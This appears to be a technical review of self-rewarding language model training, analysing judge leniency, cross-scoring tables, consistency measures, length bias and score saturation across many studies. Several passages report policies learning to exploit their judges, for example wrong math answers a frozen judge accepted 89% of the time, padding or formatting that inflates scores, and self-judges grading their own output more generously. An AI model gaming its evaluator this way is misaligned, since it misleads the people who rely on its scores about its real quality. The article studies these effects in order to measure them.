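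Using a stronger judge in training raised scores only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the smallest policy's frozen copy with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scores on the four question sets rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points. This is probably partly because the judge used lists of criteria, and checking whether an answer mentions a particular side effect is easier than rating its overall quality.

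Meeting more criteria doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In an example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, the trained model gives advice on malaria pills. The model first says that chloroquine doesn't work against one of the two main malaria parasites, but later says that the drug works against most strains.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most labeled data. Its Qwen2.5-7B policy scores eight of its own answers to a prompt side by side, but it also trains on human and AI preference labels and on math and coding problems with answer keys. For the first 100 steps, it trains only on this labeled data. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 41.6 to 44.8, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained with a separate reward model. A policy trained on the labeled data alone, without the self-scored prompts, reached only 31.4, so the self-assigned rewards contributed to the result.

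Most of the judge's improvement came from the preference labels. Lu and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. It scored 57.2 before training, 62.4 after training without preference labels, and about 85 after training with them. They don't give an AlpacaEval score for the version without preference labels, so it isn't clear whether a judge that weak would still have improved the answers.

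### Does the judge keep agreeing with people?

Training could improve the model's answers while gradually making its rankings of answers less like people's.

In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, pairwise accuracy against human rankings rose by three points over the two rounds, to 81.7%. The evaluation set had 541 examples with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per prompt, which suggests about 190 prompts. With so few prompts, a rise of that size could be due to chance, although the other rank measures also rose.

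Yuan and colleagues also report how often an answer the model scored a perfect 5 was the one people ranked highest. This share rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. With an average of 2.85 answers per prompt, a random answer would be ranked highest about 35% of the time. A perfect score was therefore only modest evidence that people considered an answer the best, and it was not much stronger evidence after two rounds of training.

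Wu and colleagues tested the judge's agreement with people or GPT-4 in three ways. In the first test, the judge ranked 580 answers to 190 Open Assistant prompts, and people had already ranked the same answers. In the second, the judge scored seven answers to each prompt, all by the original Llama 3 model, and GPT-4 compared the judge's highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one. The third used 170 pairs of answers by the same Llama 3 model, and GPT-4 had already chosen a winner in each pair. The table shows the results for the version with the meta-judge, excluding ties.

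| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4, pairs chosen by the judge | Agreement with GPT-4, pairs fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 64.6% | 73.5% | 51.8% |
| After round 1 | 62.0% | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| After round 2 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| After round 3 | 65.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% |
| After round 4 | 64.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% |

Agreement with people peaked after the second round, the last one with judge training, and then fell back to where it had started. Wu and colleagues describe a notable increase, which fits only the second round. The 190 prompts yield roughly 600 pairs of answers, so each figure would have a margin of error of about ±4 points if the pairs were independent. They aren't, so the margin could be as large as ±7. The 6.3-point rise in the second round may be real, but the 3.5-point decline afterward is too small to distinguish from chance.

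The judge's agreement with GPT-4 on pairs chosen by the judge fell in the first round, then rose by more than 10 points, ending about 6 points above its level before training. The version without a meta-judge ended almost as high, at 78.4%, so judge training can't be the main reason for the increase.

About half of these pairs were ties. Wu and colleagues also report 64.5% agreement after the fourth round when ties count as half, which is consistent with the 79.3% only if 51% of the pairs were ties. The judge had given the two answers in each pair different scores, so most ties probably came from GPT-4 changing its verdict when the answers switched places. The 79.3% therefore covers only the pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference.

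The judge also selects a new set of pairs in each round, so agreement can rise because the judge ranks answers better overall or because it has become better at finding one very good answer and one very bad one. The second skill helps training because the loop builds its preference pairs the same way. On the pairs fixed in advance, agreement rose from 57.2% after the first round to 59.5% after the fourth, well within the margin of error of about ±7 points for 170 pairs.

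The tests in the first two columns use different answers as well as different raters, so they can't establish that the judge was moving away from people and toward GPT-4. People ranked the Open Assistant answers, while GPT-4 compared answers by the original Llama model. The judge may just have become better at judging text like its own, and people might have agreed with it there too. To find out, researchers would need human ratings of the same pairs that GPT-4 compared.

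The results suggest that the judge kept its ability to rank answers over four rounds. But like the rank measures in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, they don't cover the trained policy's own answers or how high the scores were. Wu and colleagues found that the scores shifted toward the maximum of 5.

### Claude 2 and the missing averages

Yuan and colleagues used an external judge to decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, every 200 steps, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. Claude 2 didn't choose any of the preference pairs, but if the answers had started to get worse partway through a round while the model's own scores kept rising, this check could have ended the round before the decline showed up in the results. The rising win rates therefore don't show what would happen in a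 loop with no outside check, where the gap could grow larger.

Wu and colleagues also chose among checkpoints. In the version with the meta-judge, they kept the model after six passes through the data in the first round, four in the second, and two in each of the last two rounds. They don't explain how they made these choices.

Neither paper measures the self-favoring gap. Even in their appendices, neither reports both the average self-assigned and average external scores for the same answers in every round. Yuan and colleagues report no average self-assigned scores by round. Wu and colleagues plot the distribution of the judge's scores, but only up to the second round and without external scores for the same answers. The win rates can't replace the missing external scores, because a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo and a score out of five are on different scales.

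Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring the gap, since GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from each round with the same five-point prompt that the model used on itself. But they report only the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers. If they had also published GPT-4o-mini's average score and the model's own average for the same answers, readers could have calculated the gap directly.

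## Have the answers improved, or has the judge become more generous?

Self-rewarding training changes the answers and the judge at the same time. Researchers can't separate the two changes using the training log alone, because in each round the judge scores only that round's answers. To separate them, they can save a copy of the model after every round and have each copy score the answers from the other rounds.

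### The cross-scoring table

Researchers first set aside some prompts that never appear in training. Each saved checkpoint answers them and then scores every checkpoint's answers, always with the same judging prompt and the same number of judgments per answer. The averages fill a table with one row per judge and one column per set of answers. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Old answers | New answers |
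|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| New judge | 4.6 | 4.75 |

The self-assigned scores are 4.1 (old judge, old answers) and 4.75 (new judge, new answers), a rise of 0.65 points.

Within a row, the judge stays the same, so any difference comes from the answers. The old judge gives the new answers 0.2 points more than the old ones, which is the answer effect. Within a column, the answers stay the same, so any difference comes from the judge. The new judge gives the old answers 0.5 points more than the old judge did, which is the leniency effect. The two effects add up to 0.7, slightly more than the actual rise. The difference is the remainder:

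remainder = 4.75 − 4.6 − 4.3 + 4.1 = −0.05

The remainder is the extra credit the new judge gives specifically to the new answers. Here it is slightly negative, perhaps because scores close to 5 have little room to rise. A positive remainder would be more worrying, since it could mean the judge had become especially generous toward the kind of answer the policy now writes.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out scientific tasks, uses the same arithmetic to measure self-preference. Two of its three judges are also among the models it tests. The benchmark subtracts a judge's average score for other models' work from its average score for its own, then subtracts the same difference calculated from the other judges' scores. The strictest judge on the panel was markedly less strict with its own work, so strict scoring overall does not rule out self-preference.

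The size of each effect depends on which judge or set of answers is used to measure it. The answer effect is 0.2 with the old judge and 0.15 with the new one, while the leniency effect is 0.5 on the old answers and 0.45 on the new ones. Publishing all four averages lets readers calculate either version.

The answer effect is an improvement only in the old judge's view. A policy can also learn to write answers that this judge overrates, as Zhou found when a frozen judge accepted 89% of a trained model's wrong math answers, up from 65%. Detecting that requires external scores. Suppose people's ratings of the same answers rise by only 0.1 points in the invented example. The drift of the self-favoring gap is then 0.55 points, which breaks down as follows:

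drift = leniency effect + remainder + (answer effect − external rise)
= 0.5 − 0.05 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.55

The part in parentheses is how much the old judge overrates the change in the answers. It is small here, but it may affect training more than leniency does. Adding the same bonus to every score leaves the preference pairs unchanged, but overrating a certain kind of answer trains the policy to produce more of that kind.

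Exam providers face a similar problem when they reuse a question that people have to grade. In trend scoring, raters the second time also rescore some of the answers from the first, which shows whether scoring has become more lenient or stricter. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes several ways to choose those answers, such as taking equal numbers from each score level or matching the original distribution. Taking equal numbers would be useful in a self-rewarding loop, where most answers already score 4 or more, because an average over mostly strong answers would barely change if the judge became more lenient only toward weak ones.

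Filling the full table takes far fewer judgments than the training itself. Four rounds produce five checkpoints, including the starting model, so the table has 25 averages. If each average covers 200 answers, each judged three times, the table takes 15,000 judgments. A single round of training by Wu and colleagues uses up to 385,000.

Some questions can be answered with only part of the table. In *VeriFine* (2026), the judge and the policy both change from round to round, but a fixed evaluator grades every version of the policy by comparing its answers with references. Its score for the policy's reasoning rose from 60.6 before training to 67.7, 70.6 and 71.6 over three rounds. Because the evaluator stayed the same, more lenient grading can't explain this gain. To find out whether the loop's own judge had become more generous, successive judges would have to score the same answers, which would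 fill one column of the table.

### A judge that gave the same model higher scores

The clearest case of growing leniency comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment with the meta-judge, in which the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training.

The average score rose by at least 0.6 points, two-thirds of the remaining distance to the maximum, because the judge became more lenient. The trained policy wrote none of the scored answers. According to the 2024 preprint, the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each validation prompt, and the judges scored each answer eleven times. The published version of the paper doesn't state which answers the judge scored, so readers could mistake the rise for an improvement in the policy.

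Wu and colleagues don't say whether the 4.1 belongs to Meta's released model or to the version they had fine-tuned on judging examples. If it belongs to the released model, the fine-tuning may account for part of the rise.

The new judge is more generous than the old one, but its scores are not necessarily less accurate. The old judge may have been too strict, and only external scores for the same answers could show which level was right. But the judge's choices matched GPT-4's about as often after the second round as before the first, so its ability to rank answers changed little.

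The judge also began to give scores of 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although it was told to use whole points. Wu and colleagues note that these values at least allow finer distinctions among good answers. They may also have helped judgments win the meta-judge's comparisons, since a judgment that makes a minor criticism and gives a 4.9 can still beat one that gives a 4.

### How a preference for high scores becomes training data

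Each pair used in judge training contains two judgments of the same answer, which may give it different scores. If the meta-judge systematically prefers the judgment with the higher score, DPO directly trains the judge to be more generous, which training on pairs of answers does not do.

When two judgments had different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time in the second.

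Judge training uses the answers whose eleven scores vary most, so the judgments often disagree about the score. Suppose two of them give an answer a 3, six give it a 4, and three give it a 5. A meta-judge that nearly always prefers the higher score will choose the 5s over the 4s and the 4s over the 3s. In the first round, the higher score had a 63.0% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.5 on the Elo scale, so chance could still decide which judgment ranked highest. By the second round, the chance was 97.7%, a lead of about 3.7, and the ranking largely followed the scores. A judgment that gives a 5 then becomes the preferred example and one that gives a 3 becomes the rejected example, even if the answer deserved a 3.

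The method's correction for position bias can't remove the meta-judge's preference for higher scores, because the judgment with the higher score wins in either position. Position bias also grew. When two judgments had the same score, the meta-judge chose the first one 47.8% of the time in the first round and 87.8% in the second. By then, score and position together predicted most of its decisions, so the reasoning in the judgments could have had little effect.

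The bias may have reinforced itself, because the judge and the meta-judge share the same weights. Training the model to write generous judgments could also have strengthened its preference for them as meta-judge. Wu and colleagues didn't test this directly. They also don't show how scores changed in the version without a meta-judge, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.6-point rise would have happened anyway. Adding a column for that version to the cross-scoring table would show how much, and scores from the third and fourth rounds would show whether the judge stayed generous after judge training ended.

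### Replaying an external judge's decisions

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared a changing model's judgments with those of a fixed external judge throughout a training run. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as approving certain payment requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote criteria for each task and decided whether each attempt met them, and its verdicts determined the rewards.

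To test whether the policy could have done the judging itself, the researchers sent GPT-5.4's scoring prompts from each training step to the policy's checkpoint from the step before. Only the model answering them changed. The policy agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%.

Most of the errors were lenient. The policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. (An error here means a disagreement with GPT-5.4, which may itself have been wrong.) The policy also became more lenient as training went on, although the overall agreement rate barely showed it:

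| | First quarter of training | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, as a share of all verdicts | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Share of these failed criteria that the policy passed | 22.1% | 34.9% |
| Lenient errors as a share of all verdicts | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. The policy became much more likely to overlook a failure, but there were fewer failures, so lenient errors rose by only 1.3 percentage points. An agreement rate can therefore change little even as the judge becomes more lenient, if the answers also improve.

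GPT-5.4 supplied all the rewards in this run, so self-rewarding can't have caused this trend. The replay also doesn't prove that the policy's standards changed, because the attempts, the criteria and the checkpoint all changed from step to step, and GPT-5.4 wrote later criteria for a more capable policy. Gandhi and colleagues think agreement dropped slightly because the criteria came to require finer distinctions. Researchers could isolate any change in leniency by having early and late checkpoints judge the same attempts against the same criteria.

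Gandhi and colleagues consider lenient errors less harmful than strict ones, because wrongly passing a criterion narrows the differences between attempts without reversing their order. That is true for a single criterion, but lenient errors can reverse the order of total scores. If one attempt fails two criteria and another fails one, a judge that overlooks both failures in the first attempt but catches the one in the second will rank the worse attempt higher.

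A judge that writes its own criteria can also be generous by choosing easy ones. When the policy merged proposed criteria into a final list, it kept an average of 15.3 per task, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5.4. A fixed scorer then applied both lists to the same attempts. For 46.5% of GPT-5.4's criteria, at least one attempt failed, compared with 31.3% of the policy's. If the criteria get easier, the pass rate will rise even when the judge applies each one correctly. A cross-scoring table for such a loop should therefore include one version with fixed criteria and another in which each judge writes its own.

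### Can a judge's agreement with itself show that it is right?

Some researchers compare how different versions of a judge rank the same answers. Rankings don't show how high the scores are, so these comparisons can't detect a judge that has become uniformly more generous.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares how successive checkpoints rank the same five answers. The rankings use the reward implied by DPO rather than a score out of five. This reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write an answer than the starting model. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that the current model and the previous round's model put in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would have a consistency of about 0.5.

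In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Llama 3, consistency between the current and previous models' preferences was 0.39 after the first round and 0.46 after the second. Random noise alone would give about 0.5, so the first round seems to have systematically reversed some preferences. The two models chose the same best and worst answers, and so would have built the same training pair, for only 3% of prompts after the first round and 12% after the second, compared with 5% expected by chance.

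If one answer in each pair is better, at least one of the two judges is wrong whenever they disagree. So with a consistency of 0.46, their average accuracy can't exceed 73%.

High consistency doesn't provide a similar guarantee. The *CREAM* method gives less weight to preferences when successive models disagree. In the main comparison, it raised consistency to 0.73 after the first round and 0.92 after the second. (Another table in the paper gives 0.39 for the first.) But the models' ranking accuracy on separate data was still no higher than about 70%. If the 0.92 and 70% figures applied to the same pairs, the current model would be wrong on at least 30% of them and disagree with its predecessor on only 8%, so both models would make the same mistake on at least 22%.

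Successive models are likely to share mistakes because each starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on preferences that the predecessor chose. In later rounds with *CREAM*, consistency stayed between 0.81 and 0.89, while average accuracy on five question-answering and math benchmarks rose from 83.4% to 83.7%, then fell to 82.7%. *CREAM* still did much better than the ordinary loop, whose accuracy fell from 81.0% after the first round to 68.6% after the fifth.

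The same problem occurs in judges that aren't being trained. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* and found that high consistency between repeated judgments often masked severe position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time if the order stays the same.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the judgments a single checkpoint of Mistral 7B gave through the usual judging prompt with those from the reward implied by DPO. On new pairs of answers, the two methods disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time over three rounds, about the rate expected by chance. On pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on, they disagreed 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% of the time.

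Agreement between the two methods was still useful evidence. On RewardBench, both methods were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed than either was overall, as expected if their mistakes were at least partly independent. For example, if each method is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are fully independent, both are right on 36% of pairs and both are wrong on 16%, so they are right on 69% of the pairs where they agree.

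In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with instruction-tuned Mistral, however, accuracy on the pairs where the two methods agreed fell gradually over the rounds. One possible reason is that DPO trains the implied reward on preferences from the judging prompt, so the two methods may increasingly make the same mistakes.

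## How much of the rise comes from longer answers?

In the first self-rewarding experiment, Yuan and colleagues found that the model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts averaged 1,092 characters before it trained on its own scores, 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. Its win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the same rounds. They acknowledged that length "may be a factor in relative performance", but without a correction for length, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from longer answers. In later experiments that do correct for length, most of the rise in win rate remains.

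Length could have had a large effect. The model had to beat answers by GPT-4 Turbo that averaged 2,049 characters, and its own answers went from about half that length to about a quarter longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 2.1's win rate on this benchmark rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when they changed only its instructions, asking it to answer with as much detail as possible. The gain was 8.7 points, compared with 10.5 points for two rounds of self-rewarding training.

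### How a slight preference for length builds up

The judging prompt used by Yuan and colleagues awards several points for covering more of the question, and only the fifth point depends on leaving out unnecessary material. A longer answer therefore has more ways to gain points than to lose them.

Choosing the best and worst of several answers turns a weak preference for longer answers into a clear length difference in the training data. Suppose the correlation between the judge's scores and answer length is only 0.2, and both follow a normal distribution. With four answers per prompt, the highest-scoring answer will be longer than the lowest-scoring one by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, or about 165 characters if the standard deviation of length is 400 characters. With seven answers per prompt, the average difference is about 216 characters.

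DPO can then lengthen answers by far more than the length difference within the training pairs. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on two sets of human preferences. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in one set and 8% longer in the other, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long. The effect was stronger with a smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point. In a self-rewarding loop, the longer answers become the candidates for the next round, where the judge again favors length.

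### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fit a regression to the AI judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the reference model, and d is the difference in length between their answers to a prompt. Dividing d by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, each additional paragraph counts for less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the prompt and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the model's chance of winning. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all prompts with the length term set to zero.

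Suppose θ is −0.8, φ is 1, and each of the model's answers is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. If we ignore prompt difficulty, the model wins 49% of comparisons before the correction and 31% after it.

The correction removes much of the effect of length. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

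Length-controlled win rates still depend partly on answer length. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate was 18.2% with the concise instruction and 30.3% with the verbose one. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a single Llama 3 8B model varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long its answers were supposed to be. Part of this variation may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

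The length difference must also vary from prompt to prompt for the regression to separate the effect of length from the model's general advantage. If training made every answer longer by the same amount, the regression would attribute most of the effect to the model itself, because Dubois and colleagues limit the size of φ. They do this to stop developers from raising a model's score by cutting its bad answers short.

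The correction covers only preferences about length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a subset of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human raters. A policy that learned to add headings could therefore raise its length-controlled win rate without improving its content.

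A length-controlled win rate also doesn't estimate how often people would choose the model's answers, because people care about length too. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with those it wrote when asked to be concise or detailed. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones and the ordinary ones to the concise ones. The researchers concluded that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information in an answer. Setting the length term to zero may therefore also remove credit for information that people find useful.

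### How much of the rise remains after the correction?

The table compares the starting model with the model after the last round in four AlpacaEval experiments.

| Experiment | Average length in characters | Rise in raw win rate | Rise in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Yuan and colleagues) | 1,092 → 2,552 | 10.5 points | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Wang and colleagues) | 1,324 → 1,882 | 13.7 points | 11.2 points |
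| Llama 3 8B, no meta-judge (Wu and colleagues) | 1,943 → 2,005 | 10.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Llama 3 8B, meta-judge (Wu and colleagues) | 1,943 → 2,003 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, answers became 42% longer, and correcting for length removes 2.5 points of the 13.7-point rise, or about a fifth. On the log-odds scale that the regression uses, the correction removes closer to 30%. On Arena-Hard, however, the model's answers became 6% shorter over the four rounds, while its score rose from 6.3% to 8.8%.

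In Wu and colleagues' experiment, answers became only 3% longer, so length can explain very little of the rise. They credit their length rule for this stability, but the version without a meta-judge didn't use the rule until the fourth round. In the first round, they removed only pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters, and they describe no length control for the second and third. Answers still averaged 1,983, 1,940 and 1,967 characters in those three rounds.

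Self-rewarding training therefore doesn't always make answers much longer. One possible reason is that this model already wrote nearly 2,000 characters per answer before training, while the model in the first experiment began at 1,092. Wu and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to keep in each round, which may have limited the growth.

### The length rule and what happens without it

The length rule treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good and uses length to choose among them. A parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how close the scores have to be. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the two bands are:

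top band: from (1 − ρ) × S_max + ρ × S_min up to S_max

bottom band: from S_min up to (1 − ρ) × S_min + ρ × S_max

The shortest answer in the top band becomes the preferred answer, and the longest in the bottom band becomes the rejected answer. When ρ is 0, the scores alone determine the choice.

Suppose a model writes these seven answers to a prompt:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
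| Score | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Characters | 2,400 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,200 | 1,600 |

Without the rule, the training pair is A over G, and the preferred answer is 800 characters longer than the rejected one. With ρ at 0.3, the top band runs from 4.5 to 4.8 and the bottom band from 3.8 to 4.1. The pair becomes B over F, and the preferred answer is 500 characters shorter. But the score difference shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6, so the pair is weaker evidence about quality.

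Wu and colleagues tested three settings in the fourth round of the version without a meta-judge, starting each run from the same round-3 model.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 34.6% | 34.9% | 1,967 |
| After round 4, rule off | 36.1% | 34.7% | 2,063 |
| After round 4, ρ = 0.1 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 2,005 |
| After round 4, ρ = 0.3 | 32.0% | 35.8% | 1,806 |

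Without the rule, the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points in the fourth round but the length-controlled rate fell slightly, so longer answers could account for the whole gain. With ρ at 0.3, the raw rate fell by 2.6 points while the length-controlled rate rose by 1.0.

The two measures rank the three round-4 models in opposite order, so external ratings can seem to rise or fall depending on which measure is used. The length-controlled rates differ by 1.1 points, well within a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the rule improved the answers.

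The version with the meta-judge needed a stronger rule. In the fourth round, its answers grew from 2,064 to 2,212 characters with the rule off, and bringing them down to 2,003 required a ρ of 0.4.

### When the external judge also prefers long answers

If longer answers raise the external judge's scores as much as the model's own, the self-favoring gap stays small, even if people don't find the answers any better.

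Suppose answers grow by 1,500 characters, about as much as in the first self-rewarding experiment, with no other change in quality. The part of the drift that comes from length is the growth in length multiplied by the difference between the two raters' preferences for length. This table shows the result for three external raters, with invented numbers on a five-point scale:

| Rater | Points per 1,000 extra characters | Rise in score | Drift of the gap |
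|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.30 | 0.45 | – |
| Judge that prefers long answers | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| People | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Judge that penalizes long answers | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.60 |

The same training run has a drift of 0.06, 0.36 or 0.60 points, depending on where the external scores come from. Correcting only the external score for length doesn't solve this if people value some of the added text. That correction would count the full 0.45 points as drift, although people consider 0.09 of them deserved.

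Using an external judge doesn't necessarily remove the preference for length. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a large separate reward model, to choose the first round's training pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell from 25.5% to 24.6%. With self-judging and the meta-judge, it rose to 27.9%. They suspect that the reward model was biased toward long answers, but they didn't test this.

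### Do current judges still prefer length?

Recent studies disagree about how strongly judges prefer longer answers, partly because they measure the preference in different ways. *Reliability without Validity* correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice, using pairs from MT-Bench. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including models from early 2026. These values are surprisingly small, because with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would often produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. The measure may therefore be canceling out part of the effect, for example by combining both orders of a pair.

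Soumik tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should rate these pairs as ties. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer minus the share where it picks the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias toward the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
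| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as ±0.28, so only the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B are clearly different from zero. All five judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time. This is reasonable, so a preference for longer answers in ordinary pairs isn't always a bias. Padding tests distinguish bias from reasonable preference better than a correlation can, because the added text isn't supposed to contribute anything.

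Answer keys also let researchers measure a judge's length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines this bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 85% of the time when the better answer is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter has a bias of 20 percentage points.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to five reward models, which are models trained to score answers. For each grade-school math problem, the researchers paired a wrong answer with either a short correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded version of it (477 words on average). An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases, but all five had a significant length bias. An older model favored the padded answers. Several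 newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized the padding and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one. A judge that penalizes length would make the self-favoring gap look too large when a policy's answers get longer.

Tests on fixed answers don't necessarily predict what happens in training. Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rewards from a Skywork V2 reward model, and its answers quickly grew beyond the benchmarks' length limits. The model's score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8, but it scored 71.4 when trained with a length penalty. On another test of following instructions, the version without a penalty scored slightly higher than before training, so researchers using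 a single external benchmark could have missed the problem.

### Measuring the effect of length in a self-rewarding loop

Comparing only answers of similar length is one way to separate length from other changes. Hu and colleagues adapted AlpacaEval so that each answer competes with a reference answer in the same length range, then used it to test Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO. People preferred the answers written after DPO, but the gain in win rate was smaller with length-matched references than with the usual ones. In a self-rewarding loop, an external judge could compare answers from the first and last rounds in the same way.

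Matching lengths can also hide real improvement that comes from added information. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated an answer lower when it was the same text repeated three times, so its ratings evidently did not depend on length alone.

A regression can use all the answers instead of only the matched ones:

judge's score = constant + β × human score + λ × length

The coefficient λ measures how much more a judge rewards length than people do. Researchers can fit the equation separately to the model's own scores and the external judge's scores in each round. If λ is positive and similar for both, a small gap between the two sets of scores is weak evidence that they are accurate. If λ for the model's own scores grows from round to round, the model's bias toward longer answers is increasing.

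The comparison should be among answers to the same prompt, because some questions need longer answers than others. Human scores from only one or two raters are also noisy, so λ can include some of the real benefit of a fuller answer.

### When shorter answers fool the judge

Length isn't a reliable warning sign. In Zhou's math experiment, the wrong answers that the frozen judge rated highly were shorter on average after training than before. They were clearly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. Matching answers by length wouldn't have exposed them, and a correction that favors shorter answers could have raised their scores further.

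When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five training runs. In those three, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. In the two runs without inflated scores, that share ended at 12% and 23%. Answers therefore got longer as the gap grew in the Gemma model, but in the Qwen3 model the gap grew as the errors became shorter.

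## What happens when scores reach the top of the scale?

When nearly all of a model's answers score close to 5 out of 5, the scores barely distinguish better answers from worse ones. This problem, called score saturation, weakens training and makes the self-favoring gap misleading. Wu and colleagues, who used the policy itself as the judge, list saturation among the limitations of their experiment. Their five-point scale often produced ties, and as scores approached the maximum, further improvement became hard to detect. They add that the judge's tendency to give high scores sped up the saturation and made the judge worse at telling answers apart.

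### Ties and lost training signal

Suppose a model writes seven answers to a prompt and scores each one eleven times in whole points. The table shows invented average scores from an early and a late round, along with each answer's advantage, the standardized score that GRPO trains on.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early score | 5.00 | 4.55 | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.64 | 3.36 | 3.00 |
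| Early advantage | +1.65 | +0.94 | +0.37 | −0.06 | −0.49 | −0.91 | −1.48 |
| Late score | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.82 |
| Late advantage | +1.02 | +1.02 | +1.02 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −1.84 |

In the early round, the DPO pair is A over G, with a difference of 2 points. In the late round, A, B and C tie for the highest score, so any of them can be paired with G. The difference is 0.18 points, because G received two 4s among its eleven judgments. DPO still gives both pairs the same weight.

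A difference of 0.18 points could easily be due to chance. Five of the 77 judgments in the late round were 4s. If all seven answers were equally good and every judgment had the same chance of being a 4, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages would still be about 0.17 points.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales such small differences back up. G's advantage is therefore more extreme in the late round than in the early one.

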